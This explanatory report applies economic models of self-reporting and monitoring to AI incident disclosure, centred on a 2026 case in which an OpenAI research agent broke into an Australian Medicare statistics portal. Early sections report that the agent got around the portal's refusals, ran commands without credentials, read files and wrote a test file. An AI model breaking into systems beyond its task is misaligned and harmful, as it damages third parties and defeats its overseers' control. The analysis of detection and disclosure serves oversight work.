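# Reporting and information design for principals who oversee AI agents run by others

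## Why the principal learns late

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The firm that runs it, the operator, holds the first-hand record of what it did. Other parties, such as a regulator, a customer, or a government department whose server the agent has entered, may need that record just as much. Economists would call each of them a principal, and this report uses the word for any party that needs the information and can act on it. Reporting and information design means choosing the rules that get the information to principals, including who has to tell whom, how soon, with what evidence, and what happens to an operator that withholds it. The rules cover incidents, which are any events involving an AI agent that the principal would want to know about, whether or not a law requires a report.

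### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government statistics website. The delay that followed is unusually easy to date because the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges them as a timeline.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs it. OpenAI had assigned an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June,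 Canberra time. (Most press accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in California.) The portal refused some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as later saying that "the AI agent found a way around those blocks." The agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file.

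Apparently, nobody on either side noticed the Medicare break-in for weeks. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare break-in. At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, using an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email at 2.12 pm the next day, about 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They started checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and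 the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach from New York on 23 September.

### Three lags

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. That delay divides into three periods with different causes, so it was not one long failure by OpenAI.

The detection lag runs from the incident to the operator's knowledge of it. Here it was up to 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August. It may have been shorter, because 12 August is only the date by which OpenAI had written the incident down, and someone there may have known earlier. The disclosure lag runs from the operator's knowledge to its notice to the principal, and was at least 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September. If OpenAI's staff knew on 5 August, the detection lag was a week shorter and the disclosure lag a week longer, but the total is still 83 days. (Tom's Hardware,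 in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counted from 18 June and got 84.) The uptake lag runs from the notice to its reaching someone who can act, so its length depends on the action needed. Technicians who could fix the server had the email after 36 hours, the Signals Directorate knew after five days, and the people who could warn other departments or ring OpenAI's chief executive knew after nine.

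A reporting deadline that started when the operator became aware would not have shortened the 54 days, because an operator can't report what it hasn't found. Operators can shorten a detection lag by watching the AI agents while they run or by searching the records sooner, but that is expensive at this scale. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, with AI models doing part of the reading on around 7,000 dedicated GPUs, at more than US$500,000 a day, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Money and tooling therefore matter, as does anything that makes an operator willing to spend the money before a scandal forces it to.

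The 29 days are a different sort of problem. OpenAI had the information and had not yet passed it on, which makes this lag the one that duties, penalties and rewards can reach most directly. The uptake lag, finally, belonged to the Australian government. The email went to a mailbox that staff looked at once a day and that attracts hoaxes, as the minister Katy Gallagher conceded. No penalty on OpenAI would make a department read its post faster. A staffed contact point would, along with a standing instruction on whom to call next. (OpenAI does carry some of the blame, since it picked the mailbox.)

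In a case that came to light later, OpenAI's agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and reached non-public historical data on bushfires. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government and the Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review. The disclosure lag had dropped from 29 days to about two, but the detection lag had grown to between 91 and 120 days, depending on when in June the access happened. Public anger in September seems to have shortened the disclosure lag, but it could not shorten the detection lag because the June runs were already in the backlog of unread runs.

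### OpenAI's reasons, and what the review added

OpenAI has been consistent in explaining the 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes it as attributing the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone affected. He didn't defend that choice. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and reports a new practice of immediate notice followed by regular updates. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

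The explanation is a plausible motive for the delay but a weak justification. Once its staff started on it, Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability in about two working days, because they had access to the server. Services Australia was better placed than OpenAI to validate the vulnerability, so by waiting to validate it first, OpenAI delayed the validation. The New South Wales notice came after 48 hours, which also weakens the justification, though by then OpenAI had had practice and a strong reason to hurry.

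Tom's Hardware raises another possibility. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, and did not mention Medicare. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", which may well explain why there was no public post. Unless OpenAI was already following something like it internally, the framework is a poor explanation for the private silence, since the email to Services Australia went out six days before the framework was published.

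Australia's own inquiry has not publicly explained why the government learned of the breach late. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review, and on 10 November the government released its 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A media release from Albanese and three ministers calls the disclosure "inadequate" and says little more. Albanese had also promised to explain why government systems failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) records. No explanation has been made public. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

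Press accounts of the recommendations differ on one point that matters. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* has Australia making immediate reports mandatory. The text of the recommendation is only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes, in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), is right that this creates no duty and no start date. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027. (How long a legal deadline should be is a later question.)

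### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a standard model for situations like this. For example, a shipowner (the principal) hires a captain (the agent) to carry a cargo across an ocean. In what follows, the operator takes the captain's role, and "the AI agent" always means the software. Four features of this arrangement cause problems.

The owner can't see how carefully the captain sails, which is called hidden action. The captain also learns things on the way that the owner doesn't know, such as that a storm has soaked part of the cargo. This is hidden information. Neither would matter if the two wanted the same things, but the captain also wants an easy passage and a good name, so their interests conflict. The last feature is commitment. Suppose the owner promises before departure that a captain who reports damage will keep his full wage. Once the ship is in port and the captain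 has reported damage, the owner would rather dock his pay. A captain who expects this stays silent. The promise only works if the owner is bound by it in advance and the captain believes that.

OpenAI and the Australian government fit the model fairly well. The government could not see how hard OpenAI was looking for bad behaviour in its AI agents' runs in June and July, which was a hidden action. Nor could it see what OpenAI's security team knew from 12 August, which was hidden information. That information stayed hidden even though Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. (Whether Altman knew of the breach by then is not public.) Their interests also conflicted, which did not require bad faith from anyone. An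 operator that gives notice invites bad headlines, an investigation and perhaps a prosecution, whereas waiting lets it get its facts in order first.

The comparison with the shipowner fits badly in one respect, because the shipowner hired the captain and could write the contract, while Services Australia never hired OpenAI. An affected government has no fee to withhold and no contract clause to invoke, so any rules it wants in advance have to come from legislation or the operator's goodwill. A customer who buys an AI agent's services is much closer to the shipowner.

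Hidden information also makes silence hard to read. Let $p$ be the chance that an incident happened in some period, $d$ the chance that the operator detects it, and $s$ the chance that the operator discloses what it has detected. Assume nobody reports incidents that didn't happen. No report then arrives in two cases: there was no incident, with probability $1-p$, or there was one and it got lost on the way, with probability $p(1-ds)$. The probability that an incident happened, given that the principal has heard nothing, is therefore

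$$\frac{p(1-ds)}{1-pds}$$

Suppose $p = 20\%$, an invented figure. If the operator detects half of its incidents and discloses every one it detects, there is still an 11% chance that something happened when the principal hears nothing. The chance is the same if the operator detects every incident and discloses half, because the formula depends only on the product $ds$. An honest operator that misses half of its incidents therefore leaves the principal as ignorant as one that detects them all and hides half. A principal who worries only about concealment overlooks failures of detection, which accounted for more than half of the delay in the Medicare case, measured in days.

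A principal who doesn't want to take silence, or a report, on trust can use verification or monitoring. Verification means checking a particular report or claim, usually at a cost. OpenAI claimed in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and the government opened a forensic investigation, with help from the Signals Directorate, that could test this claim. Verification relies on ex post data, the evidence that exists after the event, such as logs, outcomes and traces on other parties' systems. Monitoring means collecting evidence on behaviour whether or not anyone has reported. An alarm at Services Australia on the morning of 19 June would have been monitoring. Verification needs a claim to start from, so it doesn't help with an incident that nobody has mentioned. Monitoring can detect such an incident, but somebody has to pay for it every day,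 even when nothing happens.

### Who sees what first

In the Medicare case, OpenAI trained the model, ran the AI agent and set the task. In commercial use, separate firms often fill these roles, with the affected party and the regulator further removed from the agent.

| Party | What it can see first | In the Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Behaviour in training and tests, and patterns across many runs | OpenAI |
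| Operator | The record of each step its AI agent took | OpenAI, which searched the record after the Hugging Face attack |
| User | The answer to the task, and perhaps a summary of the work | OpenAI's researchers, who wanted figures on medical spending |
| Affected party | Requests, refusals and changed files on its own systems | Services Australia, which learned of the breach from the email |
| Regulator | Mostly what the others pass on | No dedicated AI regulator yet; the Signals Directorate heard on 15 September |

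The affected party's row is surprising because the earliest traces outside OpenAI would have been on the government's own server, about 12 weeks before the email, since the portal was rejecting requests during the break-in. Both OpenAI and Services Australia had evidence but didn't notice it.

When separate firms fill the roles, each handover can add a delay. A user may see a finished answer and not know that the AI agent got it by breaking into someone's servers. An operator that rents its model from a developer may have a record of its own AI agent's steps but be unable to see the same behaviour at 50 other operators. The developer may be able to see that pattern but not know whose servers were broken into. The regulator is last in this chain, so by default it is the last to find out.

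### What it would take to be fully informed

A principal is fully informed if it knows of every relevant incident, has a true description of each, and has both in time to act. Australia learned too late, and its information was still incomplete after the apology. When Albanese spoke on 23 September, he named the Medicare portal and three other websites that the AI agents might have touched. By 2 October OpenAI had notified six Australian government sites. Four days later, Kwon said the company had found no further cases involving Australian websites and would adjust its approach if it did. Its review, which reached back to November 2025, was still under way. There is little public evidence on whether the descriptions of the incidents are true. Marles described the contacts with the three other websites as "entirely normal", and OpenAI's statement about patient records may be accurate, but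 the forensic results that would confirm either are not public.

The simplest way to put a price on lateness is to multiply the harm per day by the days of ignorance:

$$C = h \times (L_{\text{detection}} + L_{\text{disclosure}} + L_{\text{uptake}})$$

where $h$ is the harm that each further day does and the three $L$s are the lags. For Medicare the bracket is 54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days. Had OpenAI written within two days of 12 August, as it later did for New South Wales, the total would have been 65 days and the cost 29% lower. Same-day handling in Canberra would have taken off about 10%. Had OpenAI found the break-in within a week of its happening, the saving would have been 51%. A day costs the same in this formula whichever lag it falls in, so the cheapest day to remove is the one to go for first, and that is probably a day of uptake.

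The $h$ for this incident was likely small. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal held aggregate statistics. But each day of delay left a hole in a government server that anyone else who found it could use. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time from the detection of a vulnerability to its exploitation used to be about two and a half years and is now about 10 hours. This is a politician's figure, and Head Topics gives no source for it. If it is roughly right, $h$ should not be constant, because most of the damage can come in the first day after an attacker learns of a hole, and a notice on day three is then little more useful than one on day 29. The formula also leaves out the harm from early notices that turn out to be wrong, which was roughly OpenAI's worry.

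There are five main positions on what a principal should do about all this:

- Punish silence: put operators under a legal duty to report their own incidents, and make the penalty for hiding one worse than the consequences of owning up.
- Reward early disclosure: promise lighter treatment to an operator that tells the principal about its own incident before the principal finds it (self-reporting), and keep the promise.
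- Rely on records and inspections: require operators to keep logs that they can't quietly alter, and send people to read them, so that less depends on what an operator chooses to tell.
- Use several informants: collect accounts from developers, users, affected parties and employees as well as the operator, so that one party's silence no longer settles the matter.
- Accept partial ignorance: full information costs money and can change behaviour for the worse, so a principal may do better to choose what it will not be told.

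## The case for a duty to report, with a penalty for silence

An operator that finds an incident and keeps quiet avoids any penalty if the principal never finds out, but otherwise faces one for the incident and perhaps another for the silence. The argument for a legal duty to report is that a regulator can set penalties so that the operator is better off reporting, without hiring more inspectors. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows when this is true, and much of the later economics of self-reporting builds on its model.

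### The model with one kind of incident

Suppose first that nobody reports anything. A regulator can't examine every operator, so it examines each with probability $p$, at a cost of $c$ per examination. An operator pays a sanction $s$ if an examination finds an incident, so an operator with an incident expects to pay $ps$. Kaplow and Shavell follow the economist Gary Becker in setting $s$ as high as possible, which may be everything the violator owns. Examinations cost the regulator money and, in the model, fines don't, so a high fine with few examinations produces the same expected penalty more cheaply than a low fine with many.

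Now give operators the option of reporting. One that reports pays a smaller sanction $r$ for certain, and the regulator doesn't examine it. An operator with an incident compares the two amounts and reports if

$$r \le ps$$

Take $p = 0.2$ and $s$ = \$15 million. Silence then costs \$3 million on average, so the operator reports as long as reporting costs it \$3 million or less. (At exactly \$3 million it is indifferent, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that it tells the truth. A real regulator would set $r$ slightly lower.)

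Setting $r$ at the top of that range, where $r = ps$, also leaves the operator's incentive to prevent incidents unchanged. An incident used to cost the operator \$3 million on average, and now it costs \$3 million for certain. Because the expected cost is the same, the operator spends as much on safeguards for its AI agents as before. At $r$ = \$1 million it would still report, but incidents would cost it less, so it would have less reason to prevent them. At \$5 million it would stay silent, and the option to report would have no effect.

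A duty to report makes enforcement cheaper because the regulator doesn't have to examine operators that report themselves. Suppose 30 of 100 operators have had an incident, and the regulator examines a fifth of those that haven't reported one, at \$200,000 per examination. Without reporting, it examines 20 operators for \$4 million. If the 30 come forward, it examines 14 of the other 70 for \$2.8 million. In Kaplow and Shavell's notation, the saving per operator is $(1-F(ps))pc$, where $1-F(ps)$ is the share of parties that commit the harmful act despite the expected penalty, $p$ is the probability of examination, and $c$ is the cost of each examination.

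All 14 remaining examinations find nothing, because every operator with something to find has already reported it. The regulator still has to conduct them, since the threat of examination is the only reason anyone reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare this to keeping an army in peacetime, and think that enthusiasts for self-reporting tend to leave out the cost. A finance ministry might well also cut a team of inspectors that never catches anybody.

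In the basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act. An operator usually chooses only how carefully to run its AI agents, and incidents may or may not follow. Kaplow and Shavell cover this case in a footnote. If harm follows only with some probability and people report the harm itself, the reporting condition is still $r \le ps$.

### How much depends on the chance of discovery

The ceiling on $r$ is proportional to $p$, and $p$ may be tiny for incidents like the Medicare break-in, which might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. If the chance of outside discovery was 1%, a \$15 million penalty for silence supports a sanction of only \$150,000 for those who report. To charge reporters \$3 million, the regulator would need a penalty of \$300 million. OpenAI could pay that, but a small firm that rents its model from a developer couldn't, and a fine larger than a firm's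 assets adds nothing to the threat. A duty to report therefore doesn't replace monitoring. (OpenAI did send the email, so something other than an expected fine presumably moved it, such as the fear of a leak.)

The discount for reporting also has to be much larger than most people would guess. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the discount has to be 80% of the full penalty. In the working-paper version of their article, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) complain that reductions for those who admit harmful behaviour are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below one. In this example, a regulator that cuts the fine by a third for reporting gives operators a strong reason to say nothing.

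Fines are only part of what an operator loses by reporting. Suppose that bad publicity costs it \$2 million whenever an incident comes out, whoever reveals it. Reporting then costs $r$ plus \$2 million, while silence has a 20% chance of costing \$17 million, an average of \$3.4 million. The highest fine at which the operator would still report falls from \$3 million to \$1.4 million. If the publicity costs more than \$3.75 million, the operator would rather stay quiet even if the fine for reporting were zero. These figures are invented, but I expect publicity to matter a great deal to companies whose customers are choosing whom to trust with their data.

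### Errors, paperwork and repairs

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that an examination always reveals the truth. This is a strong assumption for AI agents, since OpenAI has needed months and thousands of GPUs to go through its own records. If examiners miss a fraction $q_0$ of the incidents they examine, the ceiling on $r$ becomes $p(1-q_0)s$. Missing one in three lowers the ceiling from \$3 million to \$2 million. Kaplow and Shavell show that such errors make enforcement worse with or without self-reporting but increase the relative advantage of self-reporting, because a regulator with unreliable examinations needs more of them and so gains more from each one it can skip.

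False positives are a more awkward problem than missed incidents. If examiners sometimes find an incident where there was none, everyone they punish for silence is innocent, because every operator that had an incident has already reported it. That is a good reason to hesitate before setting the penalty for silence at the maximum.

Handling a report and collecting the payment also has a cost, $d$. Self-reporting then saves money only if $pc > (1-p)d$. At $p = 0.2$, an examination has to cost more than four times as much as processing a report. Forensic work on an AI agent's records should easily cost that much for serious incidents, but it may not for trivial ones. Kaplow and Shavell give improper left turns as an example of a violation that isn't worth reporting.

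Arun Malik independently found a similar trade-off in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), which models a firm whose emissions depend partly on luck. With self-reporting, the regulator audits less often but has to impose penalties more often, so self-reporting may not be cheaper if penalties are costly to impose.

Robert Innes identified two benefits besides the saving on examinations. In *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), violators can clean up the damage they cause. Without self-reporting, only those the regulator catches do so, which at $p = 0.2$ leaves four incidents in five unrepaired. With it, everyone who reports cleans up. This is probably the bigger benefit for AI incidents, since a security hole in someone's server stays open until somebody tells them about it. His *Violator Avoidance Activities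 and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (2001) covers the money violators spend to avoid getting caught. A higher penalty gives a silent operator more reason to delete logs or route awkward questions through its lawyers, but an operator that intends to report has no reason to do either.

### Several kinds of incident, and half-truths

An operator can also report a small incident to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version with many harmful acts, where each party reports which one it committed, or that it committed none. The sanction for a truthful report rises with the harm, up to a maximum $\bar r$. The regulator still examines some of those who report. Anyone it catches in a lie pays an additional sanction that brings their total to the maximum, $\bar s$, while anyone whose report proves true pays nothing more.

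The chance of examination depends on what the party reported. For a report that carries the sanction $r_i$, it is

$$p_i = \frac{\bar r - r_i}{\bar s - r_i}$$

Suppose a truthful operator pays \$3 million for a serious incident and \$1 million for a minor one, with $\bar s$ still at \$15 million. The regulator then examines 20% of the operators that report nothing, 14% of those that report a minor incident, and none of those that report a serious one. If an operator with a serious incident claims that it was minor, it pays \$1 million and has a one-in-seven chance of losing another \$14 million. Its expected total is \$3 million, the same as if it had told the truth, so it gains nothing by understating the incident.

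The practical advice is to check the reports that sound harmless. In this scheme, OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records was a claim that the less serious of two incidents had occurred. The government was therefore right to conduct a forensic investigation, even if OpenAI was fully candid.

### An operator that doesn't know

Everything so far assumes that the violator knows what it did. A company that has dumped a barrel of solvent usually knows, but an operator with millions of AI agent runs on file may not. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the Medicare portal for up to 54 days. In the closing remarks of their 1991 paper, Kaplow and Shavell mention ignorance as one reason people fail to report truthfully. They suggest that a regulator could raise the penalty for false reports so that uninformed parties find out what they did, but the information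 may cost more than it saves.

A small extension of their model illustrates the size of the problem. (It is not in their article, and the figures are invented.) Let $\pi$ be the probability that an operator's records contain an incident, and $k$ the cost of searching them. Assume that a search finds any incident there is, and that it doesn't change the regulator's chance of discovering one. An operator that searches and reports expects to pay $k + \pi r$. An operator that doesn't search expects to pay $\pi ps$. It therefore searches only if

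$$r \le ps - \frac{k}{\pi}$$

The last term is the cost of searching per incident found. With $\pi = 0.1$ and $k$ = \$100,000, it is \$1 million, so the ceiling on $r$ drops from \$3 million to \$2 million. If a regulator sets $r$ at \$3 million, as recommended in the original model, every operator that already knows of an incident will report it, but the other operators won't search for incidents.

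The problem is worse when incidents are rare. At $\pi = 0.02$ the search costs \$5 million per incident found and the ceiling is minus \$2 million, so the regulator would have to pay operators to report. Real searches can also cost far more than \$100,000. OpenAI's review costs more than US\$500,000 a day, so a month of it costs over US\$15 million, as much as the maximum penalty in this example (although the review covers incidents in every country at once).

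Reserving the heavy penalty for operators that knew about an incident and hid it would make ignorance the cheapest policy, even though many people would want that limit and it seems fair. Suppose an ignorant operator pays only the ordinary \$3 million if the regulator finds its incident first. Not searching then costs 10% of 20% of \$3 million, or \$60,000, while searching costs \$100,000 plus 10% of \$3 million, or \$400,000. Even a free search would leave the operator \$240,000 worse off. The incentive not to search is strongest for the operators that expect to find something.

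### Why firms police themselves too little

Lawyers and economists had this argument about pollution in the 1990s. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the Coors Brewing Company ran an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which then sought more than \$1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise. Other firms could conclude that they were better off not running such reviews.

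In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm must pay for an investigation to learn what harm it is causing, and can then decide whether to fix the problem. Investigating also creates documents and potential whistleblowers, so it raises the chance that the regulator finds whatever the firm leaves unfixed. In one of their examples, it raises that chance from 15% to 30%.

Suppose the harm is \$3 million and fixing the problem costs \$2 million. To make an informed firm fix it, the regulator sets the fine at \$10 million, so that the expected fine after the firm investigates (30% of \$10 million) equals the harm. But a firm that never investigates faces an expected fine of only 15% of \$10 million, or \$1.5 million, which is less than the repair costs. It won't investigate even if investigating is free, although society would gain \$1 million from the repair. If the repair costs more than \$3 million,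 it isn't worth making, and investigating is even worse for the firm because it only doubles the expected fine.

This differs from the search example above, where looking was unattractive only because it cost money. The two also differ in how lenient a regulator has to be. For Pfaff and Sanchirico, the regulator doesn't need to set the sanction for disclosure below the expected penalty for a firm that hasn't looked, because the firm can also benefit from investigating by repairing what it finds and escaping the fine. The operator in the search example can't repair anything. The Medicare case was closer to the search example, since the vulnerability was on the government's server and only Services Australia could close it. When the information is valuable to somebody else rather than to the operator, the operator needs a further reason to look for it.

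Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, find the same problem in firms that are liable for their employees' wrongs. Under strict liability, a firm pays for those wrongs however careful it was. They argue that this works well for what they call preventive measures, such as locks, screening and sensible pay schemes, which make wrongdoing harder without affecting the firm's chance of getting caught. It works badly for policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, because these deter some misconduct but also raise the firm's expected liability for the misconduct that still happens.

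A hypothetical example shows how monitoring AI agents can increase an operator's expected fines. An operator has ten incidents a year. The regulator discovers 10% of them and fines the operator \$15 million for each one it discovers, so the expected fines are \$15 million a year. The operator then installs monitoring that prevents three of the ten incidents but leaves a trail that doubles the regulator's chance of discovering the rest. Its expected fines are now 20% of seven times \$15 million, or \$21 million, which is \$6 million more even though its AI agents are safer.

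Arlen and Kraakman's argument applies only partly to AI agents. In their account, much of the value of policing comes from employees behaving better because they fear dismissal or prosecution, but an AI agent has no job or liberty to lose. Monitoring has to reduce incidents in other ways, such as stopping a run early or retraining the model. Their point about liability still holds because it concerns the firm's incentives, not the agent's.

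They also find that a firm can have the shipowner's commitment problem with its own staff, who may not believe its promise to investigate and report wrongdoing when doing so will only hurt the firm. A legal duty helps because the threat of punishment gives the firm a reason to keep its promise.

### Making it pay to look

A regulator can respond to all this by charging less for what an operator finds and reports, by raising the penalty for what it fails to report (whether or not it knew), or by creating a duty to search with its own penalty. Here is what each would take in the search example, for a common and a rare incident:

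| Remedy, used alone | Incident in 10% of cases | Incident in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the sanction for reporting from \$3 million | To \$2 million | Impossible without paying operators |
| Raise the penalty for an unreported incident from \$15 million | To \$20 million | To \$40 million |
| Fine operators for not searching, with a check on one in five | \$500,000 | \$500,000 |

The lower sanction has an American precedent. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy waived the whole punitive part of the fine for a violation that a firm discovered through systematic auditing, disclosed within 10 days and promptly corrected, as long as some further conditions were met. The drawback is that a lower sanction gives operators less reason to prevent incidents. At $r$ = \$2 million, an operator saves \$2 million for each incident it avoids,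 instead of \$3 million.

Raising the penalty for unreported incidents does not weaken prevention, but in Kaplow and Shavell's model the penalty is already at its maximum. If the penalty cannot exceed \$15 million, the regulator has to raise the chance of discovery instead, to 27% for the common incident and 53% for the rare one. That would use up much of the saving that made self-reporting attractive.

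The fine for not searching looks best on these numbers. It leaves the sanction for reporting at \$3 million, and it doesn't depend on how rare incidents are, because the operator can be fined for not searching whether or not there was anything to find. An expected fine of \$100,000 (a fifth of \$500,000) equals the cost of the search. But the regulator has to know what a proper search is and whether the operator carried one out. Arlen and Kraakman count the difficulty of specifying duties, and the cost of administering them, as the main weaknesses of duty-based liability. An operator could also run a cheap keyword search over its logs and claim to have complied.

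Pfaff and Sanchirico also worry that regulators can't observe how hard a firm has looked, and they propose three things regulators could observe instead. The most familiar is disclosure, which suggests that a firm has looked because it can't verifiably report something it hasn't found. They are wary of disclosure, though, because a firm may report moderate harms to distract the regulator from serious ones, or invent a moderate harm without investigating at all.

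Another substitute is how the regulator found the violation. If it found the firm's own internal report, the firm had evidently been looking, so the fine should be lower. In the paper's example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with such a document, compared with 20% of the caught firms that did not investigate. (The paper prints fines of one-third of the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one, but the arithmetic works only if the lower fine is four-thirds of the harm.) An operator of AI agents would likewise pay less if the regulator learned of an incident from the operator's own review than if it learned from traces on a victim's server.

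Their most original proposal is "inverse negligence", an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. Criminal law usually punishes people more severely if they knew about a harm, but this fine punishes not knowing. An operator would pay it if, say, a search would have led it to switch off an AI agent that instead went on to break into five more websites. To apply the rule, a regulator needs a reasonable estimate of what different repairs cost, which may be easier to get than proof of how diligently an operator read its logs.

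Arlen and Kraakman would combine the remedies in a composite regime, with a high penalty that falls substantially for firms that have monitored, investigated and reported as they should. Even a firm that has met every duty would pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If it could escape all liability by being careful, it would have no reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how much business to do. A firm that runs AI agents would then run too many of them.

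The regulator still has to decide how much searching it wants. In the example, searching costs \$1 million per incident found, or \$5 million if incidents are rare, which is worth paying only if learning of the incident early prevents at least that much harm. It probably does for an open hole in a government server that other attackers could use, but may well not for aggregate health statistics, and nobody knows which kind of incident the logs contain until someone searches them. The model also has only one moment at which the operator reports or stays silent, so reports on day 2 and day 29 earn the same sanction unless the regulator reduces the discount over time.

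## The case for rewarding early disclosure

A penalty for silence can make an operator report an incident without making it report promptly. Suppose a regulator inspects every 60 days, finds every incident, and charges a lower fine to operators that have already reported. An operator with an incident on day 10 can wait until day 59 to report and pay the same fine as if it had reported on day 10. By waiting, it avoids headlines and investigators for seven weeks. The condition from the last section, $r \le ps$, holds the whole time.

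*Inducing Environmental Disclosures* (Wang, Sun and de Véricourt, 2016) proposed a reward for reporting that shrinks over time. In its model, an environmental hazard, such as a leak, occurs at a random moment and only the firm knows about it. A regulator that finds the hazard collects a fine and orders a clean-up, but inspections are expensive, so it also offers a payment or a reduced fine to a firm that comes forward. Under the policy with the lowest long-run cost to society, the regulator inspects at regular intervals and the reward falls between inspections. If an inspection finds nothing, the reward returns to its highest level and the cycle starts again.

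### How fast the reward has to fall

ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018), a plain summary of the research, explains that the reward falls at a rate tied to what the firm gains by delaying, and reaches zero at the next inspection. Here is a simplified version with invented figures. Each day of silence is worth \$20,000 to an operator, and inspections come every 60 days. The reward then has to start at \$1.2 million and fall by \$20,000 a day. For an operator whose incident happens on day 10, the choices look like this:

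| The operator reports on | Reward | Gained from silence since day 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$1,000,000 |
| Day 30 | \$600,000 | \$400,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| Day 59 | \$20,000 | \$980,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| Never (the inspectors find it on day 60) | \$0 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 minus the fine |

Waiting gains the operator nothing, and a slightly steeper schedule would make it strictly prefer day 10. The clock starts at the last inspection, which both sides can date, so the regulator doesn't need to know when the operator found out. (In the Medicare case that date is still uncertain.)

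The regulator needs to know roughly what a day of silence is worth to the operator. If the reward falls by \$20,000 a day but a day of silence is worth \$30,000, the operator gains \$10,000 for each day it waits, so it waits until day 59 and the scheme fails. If a day is worth only \$10,000, the operator reports at once and the regulator merely pays too much. It is therefore safer to make the reward fall too quickly than too slowly. For a large company, \$20,000 a day is probably far too low. OpenAI's 29 days of silence would have cost it \$580,000 in lost reward, about what it spends on one day of reviewing its records.

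Because of the reset, an operator whose incident is missed in the day 60 inspection can report it on day 61 and collect almost the full \$1.2 million. If inspectors miss one incident in three, the fine for those they catch must be at least \$600,000 to deter operators from waiting. If they miss half, it must be at least \$1.2 million. Wang and colleagues find that less accurate inspections should also be more frequent.

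The schedule also doesn't reward operators for looking for incidents. It only cancels the gain from silence, and an operator that hasn't read its logs gets most of that gain too. Suppose the search from the last section, which costs \$100,000 and finds something one time in ten, brings the discovery forward by 30 days. To make the search worthwhile, the reward would have to fall by about \$53,000 a day instead of \$20,000, and so start at \$3.2 million.

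### Discounts instead of payments

Few governments would want to pay \$1.2 million to a company whose AI agent has just broken into a server. They may not have to, because the operator's choice depends only on the difference between reporting today and getting caught later. If the fine for anyone the inspectors catch is \$1.5 million, the regulator can charge \$300,000 for a report made straight after an inspection and raise the charge by \$20,000 a day until it reaches the full fine. This gives the operator the same incentive to report quickly as in the table.

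This works as long as the operator can afford a fine of at least \$1.2 million. If a small firm can pay only \$500,000, the regulator would have to pay the firm for any report made in the first 35 days of the cycle. The regulator could avoid this by inspecting every 25 days, so that the highest reward is \$500,000 and the lowest charge is zero. But it would then need about 15 inspections a year instead of six. At \$200,000 each, they would cost \$3 million a year for one small firm.

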